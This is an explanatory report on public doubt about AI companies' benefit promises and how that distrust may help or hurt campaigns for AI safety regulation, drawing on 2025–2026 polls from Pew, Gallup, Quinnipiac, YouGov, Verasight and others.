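# Public skepticism of AI benefit claims and its effect on safety politics

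## What AI companies promise and what it means to doubt them

Public skepticism of AI benefit claims is the widespread doubt, in the United States and several other rich countries, that artificial intelligence will do as much good as its makers promise. A benefit claim is a public statement by an AI company or its leaders that AI will make people in general better off. The best-known claims come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is led by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Leaders of all three have also warned that AI could cause human extinction. The doubt therefore matters politically as well as commercially, because people who campaign for laws against the worst dangers of AI often cite these warnings to a public that tends not to believe the companies. The distrust might win those campaigners support, or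 it might make people less willing to listen to them.

### The promises

OpenAI makes the broadest promise. It states in its charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The charter also states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a trustee's obligation to put someone else's interests first, and company directors normally owe it to the company and its shareholders.

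Altman (2026) has since promised "universal prosperity" and a future "where everyone can have an excellent life" in *Our principles*. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They credited electrification with a good part of the 23-year rise in average lifespans by the end of the century, but granted that many of the benefits "reached people unevenly". One of their three goals for OpenAI is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

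Google DeepMind says it aims to ensure that AI "benefits everyone" and helps with humanity's biggest problems. Demis Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). His promises were mostly medical. Asked for a best case in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he looked ten years or more ahead and spoke of "potentially curing maybe all diseases with AI". He said Isomorphic Labs, a company spun off from DeepMind, aimed to cure "hundreds of diseases", according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*.

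*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, makes the fullest argument for these claims. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much the extra intelligence would speed up each field. He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come years sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool. Amodei infers that talent is the main bottleneck, so AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" and expects it to include a cure or prevention for most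 mental illness. He doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because experiments would still take time.

Amodei is "not as confident" that AI can fix inequality, including in who would get the cures, as he is that it can invent things. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about $75,000 in the United States.

Claims about new drugs are much easier to check than the promise of an excellent life for everyone, because drugs can be tested in trials. The leaders also attach conditions to their promises. Altman wrote that the good outcome "is not guaranteed" and that a handful of companies could end up holding the power. A person who doubts the promises may therefore disagree with the companies only about how likely the good outcome is.

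### Three kinds of doubt

People can reject different parts of these claims. Marta, a hypothetical retired pharmacist, spent decades dispensing drugs that newspapers had called breakthroughs but that extended patients' lives by only a few weeks. She thinks Amodei is sincere and that Medicare would pay for a cure if one arrived, but she doesn't expect one. Marta has doubt about delivery, which is the belief that the promised benefits will not come or that the companies exaggerate them.

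Dennis, a delivery van driver, expects AI to bring the promised cures and economic growth, and he doesn't doubt anyone's sincerity. But he expects his own paycheck to shrink and doesn't think he'll be able to afford the treatments. This is doubt about sharing, the belief that the benefits will come but will go mainly to companies and the rich.

Priya, an accountant, believes that AI will work and that competition will make it cheap for everybody. She bases this on using the products and watching their prices fall. She gives no weight to what executives say because she is cynical about their motives and assumes that companies say what serves them, whether they are promising benefits or warning of dangers.

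The two doubts also occur separately in real cases. In an August 2026 post, which Willison (2026) quoted, Amodei himself conceded the point about delivery, writing that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which OpenAI set up to advise it on its charitable work, raised Dennis's doubt but not Priya's. Its members wrote that they trusted the company's commitment to its mission, but they also reported public unease about a world in which "'all' too often ends up meaning 'some'".

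People who doubt AI companies' motives can draw much of their evidence from OpenAI's own documents. Fortune (2026) found that in its filings for 2016 and 2017 the organization described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By the 2024 filing, only one sentence about benefiting all of humanity remained, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, pointed out that the word "safety" was gone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI's charter still has a section on long-term safety. When the company changed its structure in October 2025, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control and held about $130 billion of equity in the for-profit business. Admirers can take this as evidence of a very rich charity, while cynics can object that the charity's wealth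 now depends on the company's valuation.

The three doubts may lead to different politics. Dennis has an obvious reason to want taxes on AI profits or limits on market power. Marta may want nothing in particular, and she is hard to persuade about extinction risk because the promise and the warning both assume that AI will become enormously capable. If she thinks the technology is too weak to cure cancer, she'll probably think it too weak to overpower humanity. Priya doesn't share that objection, but she won't accept a chief executive's word that AI is dangerous.

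### Skepticism and cynicism

Skeptics ask for evidence and change their minds when they get it, whereas cynics assume bad motives whatever the evidence. The two can sound the same in conversation, partly because careful skeptics also give less weight to people who profit from being believed, a habit called source discounting.

A skeptic can reasonably ignore a press release entirely and still accept a successful trial. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a cure is close, and an executive then announces that it is. If the executive would announce this 90 percent of the time whether or not it was true, the announcement carries no information, and the listener should stay at 20 percent. If the executive would announce it 90 percent of the time when it was true but only 30 percent of the time when it was false, the odds triple from 1:4 to 3:4, and the listener should move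 to about 43 percent.

Skeptics and cynics react differently when a company does something that appears to cost it money. In Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has backed policies that would slow the leading developers and give smaller rivals an advantage. A skeptic would look up the bills and see what Anthropic lobbied for, while a cynic would assume without checking that the policies were regulatory capture, meaning rules that regulated companies shape to serve themselves, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals.

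So no single remedy will persuade everyone. Amodei rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign" as a way to regain trust and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". That would probably win over Marta. Dennis would ask about the price, and a complete cynic could take the drug and still believe that Anthropic made it to raise the value of its shares. Survey questions about trust in AI companies usually count skeptics and cynics together, so they are a poor guide to how firmly people hold their distrust.

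### Warnings from the companies that make the promises

Risk-focused advocacy is campaigning for rules against severe harms from advanced AI. Its main concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The campaigners include nonprofit groups, academics and former employees of the AI companies. The heads of those companies also signed the campaigners' best-known document.

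The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two university scientists who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories and described the danger as coming from technology that the industry leaders "were building".

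Those signatures helped campaigners a great deal, because it is hard to dismiss a danger as science fiction when the people building the technology say they are worried about it. But the executives kept building it. OpenAI had already argued in its charter that it must be at the "cutting edge" to influence how AI affects society, because advocacy alone "would be insufficient". Some people may find this reasoning sensible, but anyone who finds it far too convenient has grounds to discount the warning along with the promise, whether or not the executives are using fear to sell a product.

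The warnings have continued alongside the promises, sometimes in the same text. After their passage on electricity, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development to reduce catastrophic risk. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his companion essay on the dangers, that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". In September 2026 a junior Anthropic employee, four months into the job, warned in public that AI could end humanity and drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A junior employee has less to gain from the company's success than its chief executive does, but the warning still reached most people with Anthropic's name attached.

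Much risk-focused advocacy has no tie to the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in a letter to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study existing harms, such as biased hiring or policing decisions, objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers. Despite this dispute, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, found that both groups thought technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously, and that both supported many of the same policies. So the campaigners may share the public's distrust of the industry while the public sees them as part of it.

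Another argument is that the warnings produced the distrust. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares Anthropic with the airlines, which learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, during a wave of threats, and then lost a plane to a bomb over Lockerbie in 1988. Gioino thinks Amodei's talk of safety likewise teaches a general audience that the whole industry is dangerous. Amodei answers that people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades and that AI is only the latest case. Neither has evidence that isolates the effect of the warnings. The airline comparison is also about selling tickets, and an advertisement that fails to sell a product can still persuade people that the product needs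 rules.

### Two hypotheses

Two competing hypotheses describe how distrust affects safety politics, meaning the contest over laws and public support for limiting dangers from advanced AI.

The control hypothesis is that people who distrust AI companies will want someone else to hold them in check. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reviews research on other subjects that gives this some support. Aghion and colleagues found in 2010 that people who trust others less tend to want more government regulation, even where they think the government is corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba qualified this in 2015, finding that people prefer regulation when they trust the government more than they trust big companies. In studies of genetically modified food, people who distrusted the food industry and trusted environmental watchdogs tended to oppose the products.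 These findings don't necessarily carry over to AI. When Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, trust in the organizations developing AI did not predict support for developing it, though they were testing support for the technology rather than for rules.

The discounting hypothesis holds that distrust hurts the campaigners. People may give the warnings less weight because they don't believe the companies issuing them. Or they may accept that the danger is real but give up on politics because they expect the companies to write whatever law passes.

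Both hypotheses can be true of the same person, who might want strict rules for AI companies and also see talk of extinction as a sales pitch. Evidence for the control hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other.

The control hypothesis predicts that poll respondents who distrust AI companies will favor regulation more than respondents of the same party, age and education who trust them. Overall percentages aren't enough to test this. If 60 percent of the public distrusts the companies and 60 percent wants regulation, as few as 20 percent might hold both views. Only a third of the distrustful would then want regulation, compared with all of the trusting, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Researchers therefore need each respondent's answers to both questions. The discounting hypothesis predicts that distrustful people will rate extinction as less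 likely than similar people who trust the companies do, or will say that new laws would make no difference. It also predicts that they will rank AI well below other concerns, even when they take the campaigners' side on it.

An experiment can get closer to causes by showing everyone the same warning and varying at random whether it comes from a company chief executive or an independent scientist. If the discounting hypothesis is right, the executive's version will persuade fewer people, and the gap will be widest among those who already distrust the industry. To test the control hypothesis, researchers would remind some participants of a promise that a company had broken and see whether support for binding rules rises. A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, can include a company's endorsement as a feature of a bill. Both hypotheses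 are consistent with the endorsement putting people off, so the more useful result is whether those people then prefer a stricter bill with an independent enforcer or no bill at all.

If the control hypothesis is right, candidates who promise binding rules on AI will gain votes, and industry money will hurt the candidates it supports. If the discounting hypothesis is right, voters will complain about AI but vote on other issues or stay home. An intermediate possibility is that voters will punish the companies over electricity bills and lost jobs but ignore the risk of extinction. Election results also depend on the economy and the president's popularity, which makes these effects hard to isolate. The most useful comparison would be between candidates who campaign on severe risks and otherwise similar candidates who attack the companies only over jobs and electricity bills.

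## What polls show about belief in the promised benefits

Polls of Americans in 2026 repeatedly found more pessimists than optimists about AI. It is harder to tell what the pessimists doubt, because most of the questions are about AI's overall effect. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but also to put millions of people out of work may answer that it will do more harm than good, and so may someone who doesn't expect it to cure cancer.

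### Expecting harm and expecting no benefit

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published that June, reported that 16 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years and 40 percent expected a negative one. Another 31 percent expected equally positive and negative impacts, and 13 percent weren't sure. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23 percent expecting a positive impact and 31 percent a negative one.

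Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults. Asked about their day-to-day lives, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good and 34 percent said it would do more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a May online survey of 3,270 adults, conducted with Bentley University. In that survey, 39 percent said AI does more harm than good, 9 percent said it does more good, and 52 percent said it does equal amounts of both. Gallup asked its question in the present tense, so the answers partly reflect what people think of the AI they already have.

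Doubt that AI will deliver its promised benefits is narrower than any of this, since a person can expect more harm than good and still believe every benefit claim. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here because it has separate questions on benefits and risks. This University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults was conducted online in October 2025 and funded by the university and foundations including the John Templeton Foundation. When asked how beneficial AI would be for society, 25.5 percent chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale, 49.5 percent chose "somewhat beneficial", and only 25 percent said mostly not or not at all. On the matching question about risk, 85.6 percent thought AI would be at least somewhat risky.

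Seventy-five percent of respondents expected at least some benefit, and 85.6 percent expected at least some risk. Those figures add up to 160.6 percent, so at least 60.6 percent must have expected both. Only about a quarter of the sample doubted that AI would deliver benefits as thoroughly as Marta, the retired pharmacist who doesn't expect a cure.

"Somewhat beneficial" is a weak endorsement, though, and many people who chose it may think the companies exaggerate. The survey's introduction also gave everyday examples of AI, such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend movies. A respondent could expect some benefit from those without believing that AI will deliver a century of medical progress within a decade.

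Forecasts of technical progress address that question more directly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, covers a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public to predict AI milestones. On questions about AI's capabilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9 percent of the time. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71 percent of cases. But few people seem disappointed with the speed so far. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51 percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 percent said slower.

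Another poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026), asked 1,604 adult citizens between May 29 and June 1 whether they agreed with lightly edited comments from public figures, including company leaders, without naming the speakers. Sixty-five percent agreed with a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 54 percent agreed with Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did (YouGov, 2026). YouGov didn't test the same statements with the names attached, so the poll can't show how much naming the speakers would have lowered agreement. Pichai's remark is also easy to accept because it leaves out whether the new ways of doing things will make anyone better off.

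### How wording changes the results

Gallup found that 9 percent of Americans think AI does more good than harm. Less than two months earlier, Quinnipiac had put the figure at 34 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, since Gallup offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac did not. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys for Our World in Data, a research website, and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

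In a second question with a middle answer, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows that question with the others and adds one from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers a survey of 1,330 citizens. The last column leaves out everyone who chose a middle answer or gave no opinion.

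| Poll, 2026 | Subject of the question | Positive | Middle answer | Negative | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% | 85% |
| Gallup, May | Good or harm in general | 9% | 52% | 39% | 81% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Society, next 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | The United States, next 10 years | 17% | 32% | 42% | 71% |
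| Quinnipiac University, March | Own day-to-day life | 34% | Not offered | 55% | 62% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Own life, next 20 years | 23% | 27% | 31% | 57% |

Pew found 31 percent of people negative about AI's effect on their own lives and Quinnipiac found 55 percent, but the results are within five points of each other when middle answers are excluded. Answers to the two questions about the country or society as a whole also match almost exactly. The remaining differences depend on what people are asked about. They are most negative about their feelings and least negative about their own prospects.

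Offering "not sure" as an option has a similar effect to offering a middle answer. Pew researcher Eileen Yam told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions, the percentage of people who choose it is in the high teens to low twenties. A pollster who leaves it out will get higher percentages on both sides.

Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But in the poll from May and June that included Pichai's remark, only 22 percent agreed with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would mean the death of every human being, no matter who built it. Half disagreed. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the difference between worrying about a possibility and predicting a certainty is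 a much better explanation for the 51-point gap.

Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He mentions an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed. YouGov ran the main polls on who will gain from AI and why companies promote it, and it recruits by inviting visitors to its website to join a paid panel. A random sample would probably also show large majorities, but differences of a few points, especially among young people, are less reliable.

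### Whether the doubt is growing

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. The figure jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The share more excited than concerned halved over the whole period, from 18 percent to 9 percent. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, with a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that can't explain why concern has barely moved in the past three years.

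In Gallup's polls, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac has asked its question about daily life only twice, and the share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the new pessimism may have come from people who had been undecided.

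Some of the 11-point rise in negative views of AI that Quinnipiac recorded over one year could be a return to earlier attitudes. Quinnipiac's series began in a year when Gallup found relatively favorable views of AI, and it has no figure for 2023.

### Medicine

People are far more hopeful about AI's effect on medical research than about anything else pollsters asked about. In the Annenberg survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, compared with 24 percent for government effectiveness, 22 percent for the creative arts and 19 percent for the economy. The same respondents were deeply pessimistic about AI overall. Even so, they don't seem to have rated everything low out of general dislike.

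Anthropic's own polling found a similar pattern. When asked about their hopes for AI, 48 percent of Americans picked curing serious diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Economic progress and an easier daily life got 23 percent each. But people can hope for a cure that they think is unlikely, so these answers don't show how many expect one.

People are less optimistic about AI in treatment than in research. In a Quinnipiac poll, 43 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, and 45 percent expected the reverse. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 44 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over 20 years, compared with 84 percent of AI experts. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences, so they know the technology well and also have careers that depend on it.

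Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 percent wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both and 14 percent wanted just the human. This casts some doubt on Amodei's view that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust, because people may welcome a drug that AI helped find and still want a doctor to decide whether they should take it.

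Amodei's essay also includes a cure or prevention for most mental illness among the likely benefits, but only 17 percent of respondents in the Annenberg survey expected AI to be good for mental health and well-being. Many of them may have been thinking of chatbots and social media, which most people have experience with, and may never have heard anyone promise a cure.

### Who will gain

The most direct question about whether AI's gains will be shared comes from The Economist/YouGov (2026), which asked 1,549 adult citizens on May 9–11 how likely AI was to "create economic gains that benefit everyone". Eight percent said very likely, 28 percent somewhat likely, 24 percent slightly unlikely and 39 percent very unlikely. There was no "not sure" option, and the margin of error was 3.5 points. YouGov (2026) reports a combined 64 percent for the two unlikely answers, one point more than the sum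 of the rounded figures.

The 64 percent includes people who doubt that the gains will be shared, people who doubt that there will be any gains, and some who merely read the question literally. Dennis, the van driver who expects growth but not a share of it, would say "very unlikely", and so would someone who expects no growth at all. "Everyone" is also a strict test, and it is hard to think of any technology that would pass it. An economist who thought that AI would make nine people in ten richer would still have to say that gains for everyone were unlikely.

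Answers about work suggest that much of the skepticism is doubt that AI's benefits will be shared. Seven in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier, and 79 percent of people in Gallup's poll expected job losses over the next decade. People who thought AI was useless would have little reason to expect this. But only 30 percent of employed people in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

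Views also vary with income. In the April 2025 poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), 60 percent of people in households with more than $200,000 a year thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59 percent of those below $50,000 expected more harm. The gap was smaller in the YouGov poll of May 2026, in which 56 percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they depend on, compared with 47 percent of those with higher incomes. Richer people may simply use AI more at work and like it, but the pattern is also what one would expect if people judged the promised benefits by what they stood to gain.

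People who expect everyone to gain from AI are also much more optimistic about it in general. YouGov found that among people who thought gains for everyone were likely, 55 percent felt optimistic about AI's long-term effects, while 69 percent of those who thought them unlikely felt pessimistic. People who already like AI may agree with any pleasant prediction about it, so the poll can't show that a credible plan for sharing the money would win people over.

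### Why companies promote AI

Pollsters seldom ask whether people believe what AI companies say. In the closest poll, YouGov asked 2,064 adults for CBS News on May 13–15 why AI companies and developers encourage people to use AI (margin of error 2.7 points). CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that "big majorities" thought they do so to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they do so to advance science and medicine and to make people's tasks simpler.

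More than half of respondents chose each of the four reasons, so some must have thought that the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. A thorough cynic would have accepted the first two reasons and rejected the flattering ones. Wanting power also doesn't make a company's benefit claims false, just as a drug may work even though its maker wants profits. The CBS results show widespread suspicion of what the companies are after, but CBS didn't ask why companies warn of dangers, which is another part of cynicism about their motives.

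Anthropic reported from its survey that only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. Anthropic chose the questions, and the result suits its image, since it presents itself as the AI company that wants rules. Some readers may still find the number more believable because companies rarely publish such figures about their own industry. When asked which steps would best ensure AI benefits humanity, people most often chose holding companies legally liable for harm (47 percent) and putting safety ahead of growth (44 percent).

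Independent pollsters also found distrust, though less of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025, though its question covered all businesses, not just AI companies. Anthropic's figure of 15 percent is probably lower because its question was about the power to decide. Someone might believe that Amodei is honest and careful and still not want him to make such decisions for everyone else.

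Many people haven't formed a view of the AI industry. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, 5 percent said yes, 47 percent said no, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to say. A year earlier, 5 percent had said yes, 37 percent had said no, and 54 percent hadn't known enough. The companies therefore gained no net support as more people formed an opinion.

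### Age and party

Young adults use AI more than older adults do, but in several polls they like it less. Pew found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 39 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 37 percent of those 50 and over. In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. The share who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 percent to 41 percent between 2025 and 2026.

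In YouGov's polls, by contrast, younger adults were more optimistic about AI than older ones. In May, 45 percent of under-30s thought AI was likely to benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. In the next poll, 45 percent of adults under 45 expected AI to affect their own lives for the better and 32 percent for the worse. Among older adults, 31 percent expected an effect for the better and 38 percent for the worse.

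About a third of younger adults expected to be personally worse off in both Pew's survey and YouGov's. The surveys differ more on older people. In YouGov's, 38 percent of those 45 and over gave a negative answer, compared with 28 percent of those 50 and over in Pew's. Pew's answer options included "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", and *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (Pew Research Center, 2026) describes older adults as the more unsure group. Some of Pew's age gap may therefore come from older people declining to guess.

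Young adults may also differ too much to be treated as one group. In the Wisconsin survey, 33.8 percent of people aged 18 to 25 saw little or no benefit to society from AI, the highest share of any age group. Those aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to expect a large benefit, at 30.5 percent. Most of the older group have started their careers, while many in the younger group are still looking for a first job. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent of Generation Z, the youngest adults, thought AI would reduce job opportunities.

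Party differences are modest on most of these questions. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. But between 2024 and 2026, the share without confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans. The parties differed much more on danger in a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

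### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI by world standards. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 32-country survey, 35 percent of Americans called AI's effect on society today negative and 10 percent called it positive, while most of the others saw a mixture. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

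The AI Index reports a larger set of comparisons from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Fifty-nine percent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024. This statement is easier to agree with than the American questions about society, because someone who likes a translation app can agree with it. In the same survey, 52 percent said that such products made them nervous.

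Doubt that AI's benefits will be shared seems to extend to more countries than general dislike of AI does. Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported pessimism about AI's impact on jobs and economic inequality, though concern was most widespread in high-income countries.

The skeptical countries are mostly rich, but many of them don't speak English. The polling firm Public First asked in 2026 whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reported that the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil, although English is an official language in both Nigeria and India. (The firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs, as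 GZERO Media pointed out.)

Wealth doesn't fully explain the distrust either. In a 25-country survey from October 2025, Pew Research Center found the most concern in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, while only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited. People in Singapore, which is rich and does much of its business in English, told Ipsos they were more excited than nervous about AI products. More than 60 percent of people in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. The distrust is concentrated in North America, Europe and Australia, and is largely absent from the rich countries of East and Southeast Asia.

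Brazil is among the most worried countries in Pew's survey and among the most hopeful in Public First's. Brazilians may have changed their minds within a year, but they could also expect AI to improve society on balance while feeling more concerned than excited about it in daily life.

Comparisons with poorer countries need some caution. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents in one online survey of workers in 47 countries were more urban and better educated than Nigeria's population as a whole. Other online polls in such countries probably have the same problem, and their respondents may be the people with the most to gain from AI.

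Opinion outside the United States is also changing, but in different directions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share agreeing that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain, all from a low base. In India, one of the most hopeful countries in Public First's poll, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by two. That was the largest increase in nervousness in any country in the Ipsos survey.

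## Whether people who distrust AI companies want more regulation

According to the control hypothesis, people who distrust AI companies want someone else to hold those companies in check. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers both the distrust and the desire for outside control. The polling firm asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent said the proposals mainly serve the companies by tilting the rules toward big firms and against new rivals, which is essentially regulatory capture. Only 9 percent said the proposals mainly protect the public. Another 15 percent thought both motives mattered equally, and 33 percent weren't sure.

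In the same survey, 89 percent supported making companies submit their most powerful AI systems to independent reviewers before release. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81 percent wanted the federal government to have the power to block a system found to pose a risk. Support hardly varied by party. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts support for independent review at 91 percent among Democrats and 87 percent among Republicans.

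### What the overall percentages can show

These overall percentages can't show whether cynicism makes people more or less willing to support review, but they do limit how large the difference could be.

The 43 percent of adults who are cynical about the industry's proposals and the 89 percent who support review add up to 132 percent, so at least 32 percent of adults must hold both views. Support for review is therefore between 74 and 100 percent among the cynics and between 81 and 100 percent among other adults. The table shows both extremes, and what the figures would be if the two views were unrelated.

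| Possible relationship | Support for review among cynics | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cynics are as unsupportive as possible | 74% | 100% |
| The two views are unrelated | 89% | 89% |
| Cynics are as supportive as possible | 100% | 81% |

Support for review could therefore be 19 points higher among cynics than among everyone else, or 26 points lower. But the percentages rule out an extreme version of the discounting hypothesis, in which most cynics reject new rules as pointless.

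"Everyone else" is also a poor comparison group, because more than half of these people weren't sure what to think of the companies' proposals. Only the 9 percent, or about 150 respondents, clearly trusted the companies' motives. The 11 percent of the sample who opposed independent review could have included all of those 150 people or none of them.

Verasight published views of the companies' motives and support for independent review by age, but not how support varied with those views. Adults under 30 were the most cynical about the companies' motives, at 53 percent, and the least supportive of review, at 84 percent. Among people 65 and over, 39 percent were cynical and 94 percent supported review. A Fox News poll of voters found a similar age gap, with 69 percent of those under 30 and 84 percent of those 65 and over calling AI regulation urgent.

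This is the reverse of what the control hypothesis would suggest, but a pattern across age groups can be the opposite of the pattern within them. For example, if review had the support of 90 percent of young cynics and 77 percent of other young adults, and the figures for the over-65s were 98 and 91 percent, cynics would be more supportive in both age groups and the totals would still match Verasight's. Older people may want more rules for some other reason. In the same survey, 56 percent of them were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, compared with 34 percent of adults under 30.

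### Comparing individual answers

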